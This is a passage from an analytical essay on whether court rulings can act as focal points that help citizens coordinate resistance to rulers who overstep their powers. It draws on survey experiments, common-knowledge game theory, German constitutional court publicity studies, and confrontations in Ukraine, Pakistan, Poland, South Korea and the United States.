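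In Graham and Svolik's experiment, some candidates said they would ignore court rulings, but only those by judges the other party had appointed. Voters still punished this position more than most other undemocratic positions. This is mildly reassuring, but every version of the position mentioned the judges' party, so the experiment doesn't show whether voters would have punished candidates more for promising to ignore the courts without mentioning party.

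Krehbiel suggested to Grossmann that Trump's supporters would find it harder to dismiss the Supreme Court than a district judge appointed by Biden, because Trump appointed several of the justices. The same reasoning applies to a captured court that rules against its patron, and it is plausible, but the results from Hungary and Poland offer little support for it. A court can also lose authority before it rules. *Can the Supreme Court Generate Public Acceptance of Election Rulings?*, based on four surveys between October and December 2020, argues that the Court had become less able to win acceptance for election rulings before anyone asked it to settle an election dispute that year.

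Dissents could weaken or strengthen a ruling as a focal point. A dissent, the published opinion of a judge who disagrees with the majority, gives the ruler's supporters a legal argument for ignoring the result. If four of nine judges thought the government had acted lawfully, it is hard to call its supporters lawless for agreeing. But a divided vote can also make the majority more convincing. When some of the ruler's own appointees vote against him and others dissent, it is harder to claim that the judges just voted for their party. A unanimous ruling leaves supporters no dissent to cite, which may be one reason why judges try to agree in major confrontations. An experiment could test these effects by telling respondents how each side's appointees had voted.

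Conflicting lower-court rulings are a more serious problem, because each side can cite one that is legally in force. If one judge blocks an order and another upholds a similar one, people can all follow the law and still end up on opposite sides. Hadfield and Weingast's requirement of a single authoritative answer is not met until a higher court resolves the conflict. In Germany, a single constitutional court settles such questions, while in the United States they usually go first to one of many district judges.

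In early 2025, lower-court judges were pausing dozens of the Trump administration's actions. Nelson told Grossmann that he and his colleagues couldn't keep track of the rulings, even though following courts is their job. News reports also routinely mention which president appointed the judge, which encourages readers to see the ruling as partisan. However, Driscoll said their early follow-up results showed people responding to lower-court decisions as well, so a single clear ruling from a district court may work reasonably well. Coordination is harder when many rulings conflict, or when the government claims to be complying and its opponents say it isn't.

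Lower courts can also help produce a single answer. In about 53% of the cases in which the US Supreme Court overturned a federal law, it affirmed a lower court's decision. *Lower Courts in Interbranch Conflict* (Strayhorn 2023) models how a lower court can draw a reluctant high court into a dispute. In the model, the government backs down to avoid a backlash if a ruling against it catches the public's attention. Otherwise, it restores its policy and punishes the judiciary as a whole, so the high court suffers even if it refused to hear the case.

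Suppose a high-court ruling catches the public's attention half the time, punishment costs the court 2, and hearing a case costs it 0.5. The model then gives three thresholds for how far a policy must exceed the high court's own view of the constitutional limit before the high court rules against it or lets a lower court's ruling against it stand:

- If the lower court upheld the policy, it must exceed the limit by at least 3.
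- If the lower court struck it down and the public didn't notice, it must exceed the limit by at least 2.
- If the lower court struck it down and the public noticed, the high court lets the ruling stand even if the policy is up to 0.5 within the limit, because reversing it isn't worth the trouble.

A bold lower court makes the high court more willing to confront the government, and public attention removes most of the danger. But the public in this model always supports the courts once it notices the dispute. If the public were divided, attention would protect the courts much less, because the government could defy them and keep its supporters.

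### Attitudes and expectations

Driscoll and colleagues describe a ruling as a focal solution to citizens' coordination problem, but their experiments measured respondents' own attitudes, asking whether they supported the action, thought it legitimate, would comply with it, or would vote for the leader. A ruling could change all of these answers by informing people about the law, or because they respect the court, without changing what they expect other citizens to do, and the coordination account depends on those expectations.

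Suppose 40 of a president's 100 supporters privately disapprove when he defies a court, but each thinks that almost none of the others do. They keep quiet, and their silence seems to confirm that hardly anyone minds. A survey would find considerable disapproval, but the president would face no open opposition from his own side.

A ruling can also change people's expectations without changing their attitudes, so the surveys may underestimate what a court can do. Democrats in early 2025 disapproved of Trump's actions so strongly that a ruling could hardly lower their opinion further. But a person who already disapproves as strongly as possible may still be undecided about whether to strike, march or give money. If a ruling leads her to expect more people to join her, she can begin to resist without changing any of her survey answers about the president. In that case, the finding that ignoring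 a court did not hurt Trump's standing among Democrats would be true of their opinions but not necessarily of their actions.

The same caution applies to rulings in the government's favour. Court approval left acceptance almost unchanged in every experiment with a control group, which suggests that a captured court can't win people over. It might still discourage them from resisting. An opponent who remains convinced that a lockdown is unconstitutional may expect others to stop resisting once the court has approved it, and so stop resisting herself.

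A modified version of the Lockdown Experiment could measure these effects. After reading the story, respondents would guess how many of the executive's supporters object to what he did, and earn a small payment if they were accurate. They would then decide whether to give part of their survey fee to a group that opposes him, and the group would get the money only if enough other respondents also gave. The executive's firmest opponents would be the most informative respondents. If a ruling made them raise their guesses and give more often while their acceptance of the policy stayed the same, neither new information about the law nor respect for the court would easily explain the change.

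## When few people hear of the ruling

A ruling can help people resist a ruler together only if they hear about it and each thinks it likely enough that the others have heard too.

In the version of Weingast's game where the ruler takes 3 from both groups, each group should challenge if it thinks the other's chance of challenging is above 1/3. Suppose that a group will consider challenging only if it hears that a court has ruled against the ruler, and that each group hears with probability 0.3. If the groups hear independently, perhaps through separate conversations, a group that has heard still puts the chance that the other has heard at 0.3. The other group's chance of challenging is therefore at most 0.3, which is below 1/3, so neither group challenges, even in the 9% of cases where both have heard.

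Now suppose both groups follow the same evening broadcast, which reports the ruling with probability 0.3. Each group hears of the ruling as often as before, but the broadcast now makes it common knowledge, so a group that has heard knows that the other has too. If each expects the other to respond to rulings, both challenge the ruler whenever the broadcast reports the ruling. Predicting whether people will act therefore requires knowing both how many have heard of a ruling and how likely they think it is that others have heard.

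### How common the knowledge has to be

Strict common knowledge is rare, since nobody can be certain that everyone else was watching. Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989) replaces certainty with a probability, *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. The two groups in the example need only common *p*-belief with *p* above 1/3. If each heard of the ruling independently with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3, they could act together without a broadcast.

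*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) explains that Monderer and Samet found an equivalent test for common *p*-belief that uses only beliefs about events, so nobody has to check an endless list of beliefs. The test requires an event that, whenever it happens, leads everyone to think it at least *p* likely that the event has happened and at least *p* likely that the fact is true. In the example, the event is both groups hearing of the ruling. Whenever this happens, each group is sure of the ruling and puts the chance that both have heard at 0.4, so the ruling is common 0.4-belief.

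Simply counting how many times people have confirmed the news to each other doesn't work, as Ariel Rubinstein's Electronic Mail Game shows. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) lists the game as one of the puzzles this research grew out of. In a version of it, group A hears of the ruling and sends B a message. B's phone automatically confirms receipt, A's phone confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of being lost. A group whose last message got no answer can't tell whether the message or the answer was lost. The chance that the message arrived is 0.09/(0.10 + 0.09), or about 47%.

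That is enough when the threshold is 1/3. But for a milder transgression with a threshold of 2/3, the groups would never act, however many confirmations they exchanged. If A has had no reply to its first message, it stays at home, because 47% is below the threshold. If B has received that message but had no answer to its own, it thinks there is a 53% chance that A has had no reply, so B stays at home too. The same reasoning applies to every later confirmation. Real people may well act anyway. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) observes that people find common knowledge hard to grasp and its practical importance even harder.

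The political scientist Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain public rituals in his book *Rational Ritual* (2001). Onlookers at a coronation learn little new about the king, but each sees the crowd and knows that the crowd has seen the same thing. Chwe also pointed to companies that sell products people want only if others buy them, such as a new type of computer. These companies have good reason to advertise during the Super Bowl, the American football final, because viewers know that a huge audience is watching with them. A court can get some of the same effect by announcing a judgment aloud at a time that everyone knows in advance.

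### Evasion that voters don't notice

Vanberg thinks governments are more likely to evade a ruling when voters probably won't notice. Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, summarises the argument that public support protects a court only if the public is likely to find out that the government hasn't complied. Germany's constitutional court has that support. In a 2011 survey, 80% of Germans trusted it, compared with 16% who trusted political parties.

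Suppose a government gains *g* by evading a ruling and has a probability *q* of being found out by voters, in which case it loses *b*. Evading is the better choice if *g* is greater than *qb*. If the loss is ten times the gain, a one-in-five chance of discovery should deter the government, but a one-in-twenty chance won't. In *Mobilizing the Public*, Grundmanns models the extreme case in which nobody reports on the dispute or rouses an audience. The government then always evades, and the court's decision has no effect on policy.

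A German dispute over party funding illustrates how a legislature can evade a ruling. In 1992 the constitutional court struck down a fixed payment to every party that had won at least 2% of the vote in a federal election. Two years later, parliament passed a law that gave parties one mark per vote, plus 0.30 marks for each of the first five million votes. Any party with more than five million votes therefore got the same bonus of 1.5 million marks, which Vanberg considers little more than the old payment in a new form. Constitutional lawyers and fifteen Social Democratic members of parliament objected, and the federal president delayed signing the law. But the bonus benefited government and opposition parties alike, so neither had much reason to make it an election issue.

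Governments can also keep a ruling from the public. Vanberg reports that Russian regional governments routinely ignored the country's constitutional court and that one of them refused to publish the court's rulings. Poland's government later used the same tactic.

The crucifix dispute is harder to explain by a lack of public awareness. The Bavarian parliament kept crosses in classrooms while the dispute had national attention, after a campaign had collected more than 700,000 signatures against the court's decision. Publicity evidently helps a court only if enough of the people who hear of the ruling support it.

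Vanberg's argument also requires less of citizens than the coordination account does. A voter, unlike a striker or a protester, can punish a government for evading a ruling without taking any risk or knowing whether anyone else has heard about it. Evidence that publicity deters evasion therefore shows that awareness matters, but not that common knowledge does.

### How courts seek publicity

Courts can draw public attention to their own cases. In most of its cases, the German court can choose whether to hold a public oral hearing, which brings reporters to the courtroom. Vanberg found that between 1983 and 1995 the court was more likely to strike down a statute if it had held a hearing. Judges may be more willing to rule against the government when the public is watching, or the most serious cases may just be more likely to get hearings.

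Krehbiel tested whether hearings increase press coverage, using 231 cases from 2000 to 2013 in which the court could choose whether to hold one. He counted the articles about each case before the court announced whether there would be a hearing, between that announcement and the decision, and in the month after the decision. Controlling for the type of case and the year, he found that decisions in cases with a hearing got about 90% more articles. Coverage of the two sets of cases showed no statistically significant difference before the announcement, and he took this as a sign that the hearings themselves attracted the press.

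This test is weaker than it sounds, because the average case had only 0.27 articles before the announcement. His regression estimate for that period implies about 140% more articles for cases that later got a hearing. That is larger than his estimate for the period after the decision, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The court may therefore have held hearings in cases that were already more newsworthy. Between the announcement and the decision, cases with a hearing did get significantly more coverage, as one would expect if hearings attract reporters, but a newsworthy case would probably also get more coverage as its decision approached.

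Krehbiel also developed a model of when a court will hold hearings and compared it with the German court's record since 1983. He concluded that the court uses hearings to protect itself against likely noncompliance.

The political scientist Jeffrey Staton studied the public relations work of Mexico's Supreme Court. According to Krehbiel, he showed that the attention a ruling gets depends partly on what the court does to publicise it. Grundmanns adds that publicity is risky in Staton's model because journalists may misreport a decision that the court has promoted.

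German data suggest that press releases do a lot to get decisions covered, or at least that the court knows which decisions will interest journalists. In *Give them the word, they sharpen the sword*, Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) searched 36 newspapers for articles published within 100 days of each of 202 decisions from 2009 to 2017. The court issued a press release for 171 of the decisions, and newspapers covered 71 of those, or 42%. They covered only two of the other 31. Overall, almost two thirds of the decisions got no newspaper coverage, although they were rulings on the merits by one of Germany's most trusted courts.

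### Why rulings go unnoticed

Some rulings are too technical to interest the public. In 1980 the German court found that the tax treatment of civil servants' pensions violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. Correcting this would have cost the government money, so it appointed a committee and cited the subject's complexity as a reason for delay. About twelve years later, civil servants complained that there was still no new law, but the court dismissed their claim because it found the delay not unreasonable.

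Engst and colleagues found little support for the idea that plainer writing would bring rulings to more people's attention. They scored texts with a readability formula for German, which starts from 180 and subtracts the average number of words per sentence and 58.5 times the average number of syllables per word. A text with 20 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores 43. The court's opinions averaged 27 and its press releases 33, so the releases were only slightly easier to read. Contrary to what the researchers expected, harder press releases got more newspaper coverage, perhaps because the most important cases are also the most complicated. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so a short, simple sentence about an obscure tax rule would score as easy to read.

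Even people who hear of a ruling may be unable to tell whether the government has complied if the opinion is vague. Epstein and Knight noted that judges who fear resistance sometimes write vaguely on purpose, and Engst and colleagues cite early evidence of this. Deadlines can be vague too. The German court can declare a law void at once, or it can declare the law incompatible with the constitution and leave it in force until parliament replaces it, sometimes without setting a date. Without a date, the government doesn't break the ruling on any particular day, so people have no obvious moment to react.

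People can miss even clear and interesting rulings when courts issue many of them. In 2013 people filed more than 5,900 complaints with the German court against laws and the decisions of other courts. Small committees of the court dismiss most complaints, which leaves the public fewer rulings to follow. The court's two senates, its main decision-making panels, issued about 29 decisions a year between 2009 and 2017, and newspapers covered about eight of those. The United States has no comparable filter for its lower courts, and even scholars who study public reactions to rulings lost track of those against the Trump administration in early 2025.

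When a court issues more rulings, people may fail to coordinate even if they spend as much time on court news as before. Suppose two groups can each follow ten rulings a year. If the court issues ten, both groups follow all of them. If it issues forty and each group picks ten at random, the chance that a ruling one group has noticed has also been noticed by the other is one in four, which is below the 1/3 threshold. A court can help by marking a few rulings as important. The German court's public hearings are useful for this partly because they are rare. If every case had one, people couldn't use hearings to judge which rulings others were following.

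The ruler's opponents and supporters may also no longer follow the same news. Suppose opposition media report a ruling against the ruler 90% of the time, media friendly to the ruler report it 20% of the time, and each group follows only its own side's media. On average, a group is almost twice as likely to hear of the ruling as in the broadcast example. But an opposition group that has heard of it sees only a 20% chance that the ruler's supporters have too, so it stays at home. Any supporters who have heard can predict this, so they also stay at home. A survey that measured only how many people had heard of the ruling would not reveal this problem.

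Social media can make it hard to guess who else has seen something. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) argue that platforms choose posts for people based on the communities they seem to belong to, without making clear who else sees the same posts. Users can then mistake the view of a small community for a broad consensus. This might cause premature protests as well as missed ones, since people who overestimate their support will act too readily. Weyl and colleagues propose labelling posts to show which communities accept them and which are divided over them. They also acknowledge that social media have helped people under authoritarian governments coordinate protests.

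Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, makes a stronger claim about personalised feeds, using a model in which people decide whether to rebel based on signals of the regime's strength. If everyone sees the same public signal, a moderately weak regime may survive or fall depending on what people expect of one another. If each person gets a private signal, there is a single outcome, in which people rebel only when conditions are extreme.

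Whether private signals discourage resistance depends on how risky it is to resist. In games with two players and two choices, the standard result is that slightly inaccurate private signals lead both players to do whatever is best against an opponent who is equally likely to make either choice. In Weingast's game, a group that puts the other's chance of challenging at 50% should challenge if the threshold is 1/3 and acquiesce if it is 2/3. Private signals could therefore help people resist serious transgressions but make it harder to resist milder ones. All of this is theory, and neither *Prosocial Media* nor Ova's argument about feeds is based on measurements of how much the audiences for court news overlap.

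### Whether courts make citizens less watchful

If people rely on judges to raise the alarm, as in Law's account of courts, they may stop watching the government themselves, and perhaps stop paying attention to the judges too.

Landau (2017), in *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review*, distinguishes two theories of how courts relate to their supporters. In the substitute theory, a court adds little where politicians or citizens already protect a constitutional rule. In the complement theory, a court achieves little without supporters who bring cases and press for compliance. The worry about watchfulness goes further than the substitute theory, because it implies that a court can weaken the protection that politicians or citizens would otherwise provide.

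Landau cites two scholars who make similar arguments. Mark Tushnet argues that legislators neglect constitutional questions partly because judicial review gives them less reason to consider these questions themselves. Gerald Rosenberg compares courts to flypaper because they attract reformers who would achieve more through politics. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern legislators and activists, who follow public affairs much more closely than most citizens.

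Citizens who watch their ruler less closely because they have a court can end up worse off if most of its rulings go unreported. Suppose, using invented figures, that citizens without a court would notice 40% of a ruler's transgressions. With a court, they notice only 10% themselves, but the court exposes half of the rest. If they hear of every ruling, they learn of 55% of all transgressions (10% + 45%), more than they would without the court. If they hear of only half the rulings, they learn of 32.5% (10% + 22.5%), which is less than they would without it.

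There is also evidence that courts can make people more watchful. Landau cites Michael McCann's study of American campaigns for equal pay, in which litigation raised awareness of rights and helped to build a movement. A ruling can mobilise its opponents too. Many scholars think this happened after Roe v. Wade, the 1973 US Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion, although others argue that the backlash had begun earlier or had different causes. These were prominent disputes with organised groups on at least one side, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to a ruling on pension taxes.

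India's Supreme Court shows what can happen without such groups. From the late 1970s it accepted even handwritten notes and newspaper articles as petitions, and it recognised new rights for prisoners, women and minorities. Charles Epp, whose research Landau describes, found that these changes made little practical difference because India had few organisations with the money and lawyers to follow one victory with many more cases. Well-funded legal organisations did this in the United States during the 1960s and 1970s.

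Landau concludes that both theories are right in different circumstances, and that courts probably contribute most when they have enough outside support to be effective but not so much that the constitutional rule would be safe without them. He also cites a study in which Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that constitutional protection has more effect in practice on rights that create organisations, such as the rights to form unions and political parties. These organisations can also draw attention to rulings. A union can employ someone to read technical rulings and tell its members when one matters, and members who hear about it at a union meeting will know that the others have heard it too.

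## Confrontations between courts and rulers since 2004

The clearest evidence for the coordination account would be a case in which a court rules against the ruler, people who had kept quiet then begin to resist together, and the ruler gives way. None of the five confrontations below followed that order. Where the ruler gave way to resistance, the resistance was usually well under way before the court ruled.

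A ruling can still matter in such cases, because people who are already resisting have to agree on what they want and when to stop. The table covers the main rulings.

| Ruling | Protests beforehand | Who had withdrawn support | What the ruler did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 3 December 2004: annuls the presidential runoff | Huge, for eleven days | City councils, journalists, parliament, parts of the security forces | Accepted a repeat vote |
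| Pakistan, 20 July 2007: reinstates the chief justice | Large, for four months | Lawyers | Complied |
| Pakistan, 3 November 2007: forbids emergency rule | Earlier that year | More than half of the senior judges | Ignored it and detained judges |
| Poland, 9 March 2016: voids a law on the constitutional court | Large, for three months | Hardly anyone the government relied on | Refused to publish it for two years |
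| South Korea, 4 April 2025: removes the president | Large, on both sides | Parliament, including some of his own party | Left office |
| United States, 10 April 2025: requires steps to bring back a deported man | Scattered | Hardly anyone the president relied on | Delayed for two months |
| United States, 20 February 2026: strikes down tariffs | None to speak of | Hardly anyone the president relied on | Ended them and imposed others |

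### Ukraine's repeated runoff

Ukraine's prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych, was the government's candidate in the presidential runoff of 21 November 2004. He led Viktor Yushchenko by about three points in the official count, but exit polls had favoured Yushchenko and observers reported widespread fraud. Crowds filled the centre of Kyiv the next day and stayed for weeks.

Much of what a ruling should set off, according to the theory, had already happened when the Supreme Court annulled the result. Several city councils had refused to recognise Yanukovych, and parliament had passed a vote of no confidence in his government. On 28 November more than 10,000 interior ministry troops set out for Kyiv, then turned back after officers in the army and the security service warned against using force.

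The outgoing president, Leonid Kuchma, wanted a new election, which would have let his camp replace its damaged candidate, while Yushchenko's supporters wanted his victory recognised or, failing that, a repeat of the runoff. The court held its hearings live on television and ordered a repeat of the runoff by 26 December, which gave everybody the same demand and the same date. Five days after the ruling, parliament passed new election rules together with constitutional amendments that reduced the next president's powers. That bargain resembles the elite pacts that Weingast studied, since it made losing less damaging. Yushchenko won the repeat by 52% to 44%.

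The ruling therefore gave legal backing to resistance that already existed, and it probably coordinated how the standoff ended. The balance of force explains Kuchma's retreat about as well as the ruling does. If the troops wouldn't clear the square, he had few options whatever the judges decided. The judges could also see the crowds and may have ruled as they did because of them.

### Pakistan's lawyers

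In March 2007 General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president and army chief, suspended Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry for refusing to resign. Lawyers rallied around the suspension, a public event they all understood, rather than around a ruling. They boycotted the courts and marched in their black suits. When Chaudhry drove from Islamabad to Lahore in May, crowds along the road slowed him so much that a trip of a few hours took about a day. Bar associations could commit their members to taking part, which solved much of the free-rider problem that mass protests face. In July the Supreme Court reinstated Chaudhry, and Musharraf accepted the decision.

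Musharraf declared an emergency and suspended the constitution on 3 November, while the Court was considering whether he had been eligible for re-election. That evening seven judges led by Chaudhry issued an order forbidding the emergency. They told soldiers and officials not to obey it, and judges not to take a new oath under it. The order was about as direct an attempt to coordinate officials as a court can make, and it failed. The government had taken private television channels off the air, so few people could hear of the order and be sure that others had too. The generals stayed loyal to Musharraf, and the police detained judges and thousands of lawyers and activists.

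The order may have influenced one audience, the judges. About 60 senior judges refused the oath and lost their posts, whereas most judges, including Chaudhry, had taken a similar oath in 2000. But the judges had also seen from eight months of protest how much support they would have, so the order can't fully explain their refusal.

Chaudhry returned to office in March 2009 without any ruling in his favour. Musharraf had resigned, but the elected government that followed still kept Chaudhry out. The Supreme Court, staffed by judges who had taken the oath or joined later, had just barred the opposition leader Nawaz Sharif from elected office. Sharif joined the lawyers for a march on the capital, police in Lahore stopped holding back the crowd, and the prime minister agreed to reinstate Chaudhry before the marchers arrived. The head of the army had pressed for a settlement, so the government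 may have acted because it feared the army more than the lawyers.

### Poland's unpublished judgments

Before Poland's October 2015 election, the outgoing centrist majority passed a law that let it replace five Constitutional Tribunal judges, including two whose terms would end only after the new parliament met. The victorious Law and Justice party annulled all five appointments and chose five judges of its own, defying a Tribunal order to wait (Staton, Reenock and colleagues, *Can Courts be Bulwarks of Democracy?*, 2018). The Tribunal then held that three of the original five appointments were valid. The government cut the Tribunal's budget by about 10%.

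Parliament also passed a law requiring the Tribunal to use larger panels and a two-thirds majority for important decisions. The Tribunal struck it down on 9 March 2016. The government claimed that the judges had ignored the new procedure and so had not issued a judgment. It refused to publish the ruling in the official journal, the step that brings a Polish judgment into force.

The government's defiance succeeded even though the unpublished rulings were well known. Activists projected the judgment onto the wall of the prime minister's office. In May an opposition march drew 240,000 people by the city's count and 45,000 by the police's. Supreme Court judges and several city councils announced that they would respect the rulings. But the marchers were mostly people who had voted against the government, and its own voters and members of parliament continued to support it. These supporters could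 also blame the other party for starting the dispute, since the Tribunal had found two of that party's five appointments unlawful. This is consistent with the later Polish survey experiment, which found a small, statistically insignificant penalty for defiance.

Control over appointments explains the failure equally well. The Tribunal president's term ended in December 2016 and the government's choice succeeded him, so the government only had to hold out for nine months. It published the rulings in 2018 and added a note that it considered them unlawful. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, argues that courts have few defences against a determined majority. She thinks Poland's government largely succeeded in eroding judicial independence, while Israel's courts have resisted a similar, ongoing effort.

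The Polish government did give way to crowds on other matters. In October 2016 parliament dropped a proposed near-total ban on abortion three days after a women's strike. Four years later the Tribunal, by then friendly to the government, ruled that abortion on the ground of severe foetal defects was unconstitutional. Within days the ruling set off protests against the court by hundreds of thousands of people. The government waited three months to publish the ruling, although its own members of parliament had asked for it.

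### South Korea's removal of a president

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Within hours 190 members of parliament, 18 of them from his own party, got past soldiers and voted to end it, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. On 14 December parliament impeached him by 204 votes to 85, which suspended his powers. The Constitutional Court removed him the following April with a unanimous judgment that its acting president read out on live television.

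Citizens, legislators and reluctant soldiers began the resistance that defeated martial law four months before the ruling, without any court's involvement. By April, Yoon commanded nobody who could have kept him in office. Officials only had to decide whether to keep obeying the acting president, who was already running the government.

An earlier court order had met with more resistance. On 3 January 2025, presidential guards and soldiers blocked investigators who had a warrant to arrest Yoon. Police returned in much greater numbers on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside, and Yoon submitted. The warrant was equally valid both times, so the guards probably acted differently because their expectations of the police and of one another had changed.

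The April ruling mattered mainly for its effect on Yoon's supporters, because about a third of Koreans opposed his removal. Tens of thousands had rallied for him, and some had stormed a Seoul courthouse in January. After the judgment, his party said it accepted the result, and there was no comparable violence. As in Bush v. Gore, the court persuaded the losing side to stand down. Respect for the court explains this just as well as coordination does. So does experience, since the same court had removed President Park Geun-hye in 2017, also unanimously, and Koreans had seen that decision hold.

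### Partial compliance in the United States

The first major test of Donald Trump's second term came on 15 March 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to stop deporting Venezuelans under a 1798 law and to turn back any planes in the air. The planes flew on to El Salvador. Government lawyers argued that his spoken order didn't bind them and that his written order didn't cover people who had already left the country. Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in contempt, but an appeals panel threw out that finding in August.

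One man deported that day, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, had a court order protecting him from removal to El Salvador, and the government admitted that it had sent him there by mistake. On 10 April the Supreme Court required the government to "facilitate" his release, with no noted dissent. Officials replied that they couldn't make El Salvador give him up. He came back in June to face criminal charges. Neither side had to concede that the government had disobeyed, partly because "facilitate" could be read in different ways.

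The Trump administration more often obeyed orders that were harder to reinterpret. On 19 April the Supreme Court forbade the removal of a group of Venezuelans held in Texas, and they stayed. In December it declined to let Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago, and he announced a withdrawal about a week later. On 20 February 2026 it ruled that an emergency powers law did not authorise his tariffs. Trump attacked the justices, but he ended those tariffs and imposed new ones under another statute.

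The administration complied less consistently with lower courts. *Democracy*, an American journal, reported more than 400 cases filed against the administration by late September 2025. In July 2025 the Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration and found accusations of defiance or evasion in 57 of them. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month.

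Few people could have followed those 74 cases, and small violations spread across many cases make a poor focal point, however serious they are in total. That same month federal agents shot dead two US citizens in Minneapolis, and videos of both killings spread within hours. Tens of thousands of people protested, and in February the administration announced the end of its immigration operation in the state. The deaths were far graver than most breaches of a court order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of common knowledge.

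So far, the American rulings have not started mass resistance, but they have not simply failed either. The very large demonstrations of June and October 2025 were against Trump's conduct in general, and no single ruling set them off. The administration's obedience to the Supreme Court is consistent with fear of what open defiance would provoke. *Can Judicial Resistance Last?* (2025) reports that in poll after poll Americans want presidents to obey courts, although many also want leaders who will "break some eggs". Self-interest could also explain the administration's obedience, because the Court sided with it in most of the emergency applications decided in 2025, and a president who usually wins there has good reason to protect the Court's authority.

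### Why the mechanism hides when it works

The Supreme Court's record of being obeyed partly reflects which confrontations it chose. Rulers are selective too, avoiding acts they expect to be punished for. If citizens reliably rallied behind rulings, rulers would rarely transgress, and researchers would see few confrontations in the countries where rulings are best at coordinating resistance.

Compliance rates can therefore mislead. Suppose the governments of two countries are each tempted to exceed their powers 100 times. In the first country, court rulings prompt public protests, so the government exceeds its powers only 10 times, when it thinks it can win. The courts rule against it every time, and it backs down in 5 cases. In the second country, nobody reacts to rulings, and the government exceeds its powers 80 times. Its cautious judges rule against it 10 times, mostly in matters it cares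 little about, and it obeys 8 times. The second country has the higher compliance rate, 80% against 50%, but 72 transgressions stand there, compared with 5 in the first.

Epstein and Knight note that rulings regularly provoke attacks on courts, although this reasoning, taken to its limit, predicts that judges would foresee every attack and avoid provoking it. They think judges often lack good information about what politicians want and will do. Some judges also accept a reprisal because they find it easier to bear than ruling against their own view. And courts change more slowly than governments. European constitutional judges serve for more than nine years on average, while European governments last between about 500 and 700 days, so a court often faces rulers who played no part in choosing its judges.

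Famous confrontations are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Many of them happened because somebody miscalculated, as Musharraf evidently did about the lawyers. They can show that a ruling failed on a particular occasion, but they provide little evidence of how often the prospect of a ruling kept a leader within limits. Records of what leaders considered and then dropped might be better evidence of deterrence. Staton and colleagues planned case studies of this kind, including one on George W. Bush's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expected leaders who face independent courts to spend more time debating what they can do without breaking the law.

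### Comparing how long democracies last

Another way around the selection problem is to study an outcome that can be observed whether or not a court and a ruler clash. In *Legal Institutions and Democratic Survival*, Reenock, Staton and Radean (2013) asked whether democracies last longer where institutions effectively limit the state. They start from Adam Przeworski's model, in which the rich and the poor each decide whether to accept an elected government's redistribution or to fight. Fighting becomes less attractive as a country gets richer, so a compromise is easier to reach. Courts can help both sides enforce that compromise by detecting violations, separating excusable ones from serious ones, and giving people a focal point for their response. Courts can't help in this way where no compromise is possible, so good institutions should help richer democracies more than very poor ones.

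Reenock and colleagues tested this on democracies between 1961 and 2000, using two datasets with about 40 breakdowns each. They measured how effective property rights were by the share of a country's money that people keep in banks, reasoning that people who fear the state will seize their savings prefer cash. If people hold 20 out of every 100 units as cash, the score is 0.8. The analysis controlled for economic growth, ethnic and religious divisions, oil, presidential government and several other factors that might affect a democracy's survival.

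At an income of about $1,000 per person, democracy was expected to last about 10 years longer in countries with an average score than in those one standard deviation below average. At $3,000, the difference was nearly 40 years. There was no clear benefit in the poorest democracies, those with incomes below roughly $400 or $770 per person, depending on the dataset. A separate measure of how independent judges are in practice produced the same pattern.

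The jump from 10 years to 40 exaggerates how much income changes the effect. In one of the datasets, the estimates imply that raising the banking score by 0.1 cuts the risk of breakdown at any given time by about 26% at $1,100 per person and 38% at $3,000. Richer democracies already last longer, so the same percentage cut in risk adds more years to their expected life.

Causation could also run the other way, since people who expect a coup may empty their bank accounts. Reenock and colleagues reply that such fear should affect rich and poor countries alike, so it would not explain why the benefit grows with income. They got similar results using banking scores from up to three years earlier, and using only the first score recorded for each democracy. The first-score test is more convincing, because a panic in a democracy's last years can't alter a figure from its early ones. But that test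 can't rule out a lasting national trait that encourages both trust in banks and stable politics.

A similar doubt applies to judicial independence. IGCC, a University of California research institute, used data from 98 countries over 31 years and reported that attacks on courts often come after other checks on the executive have weakened. A captured court may then be a symptom of a democracy in trouble and have little effect of its own. Staton and colleagues also found that independence in practice rises quickly in the first 20 years after a country becomes democratic and keeps rising for decades. Some of the association between independent courts and long-lived democracies may therefore arise because democracy strengthens the courts.

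Formal protections such as life tenure had no detectable effect on courts' actual independence in the data, but the test was weak because it covered only 6 to 18 reforms of each kind.

Even if independent courts prolong democracy, the survival data can't show whether they do it by coordinating citizens, because courts that only exposed violations could produce the same pattern. The outcome measure is also crude for this question. The study counts a country as a democracy as long as it fills its main offices through contested elections. By that standard Poland's democracy survived, since the ruling party lost the October 2023 election and left office. But the dispute over the Tribunal continued, and in March 2024 the new government, which didn't accept that the Tribunal was lawfully composed, stopped publishing its rulings.

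### Courts that calm both sides

Staton, Reenock and Holsinger (2022) developed the 2018 working paper into a book of the same name, in which they test its argument on a century of worldwide data. They argue that courts can stabilise a regime by making leaders more careful, by making their opponents more willing to tolerate a doubtful act, and sometimes by helping leaders show they had good reasons for it.

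In the working paper's model, a leader depends on a supporter, such as a coalition partner, who can't tell whether an emergency measure answers a real emergency or is a power grab. Suppose the leader gets a payoff of 1 for keeping to the rules, 2.25 for a power grab that the supporter accepts, and 0.75 on average for one that the supporter fights. To deter power grabs, the supporter must fight emergency measures five times out of six. If a court strikes the measure down and the leader loses 0.25 by defying it, the supporter needs to fight only two times out of three.

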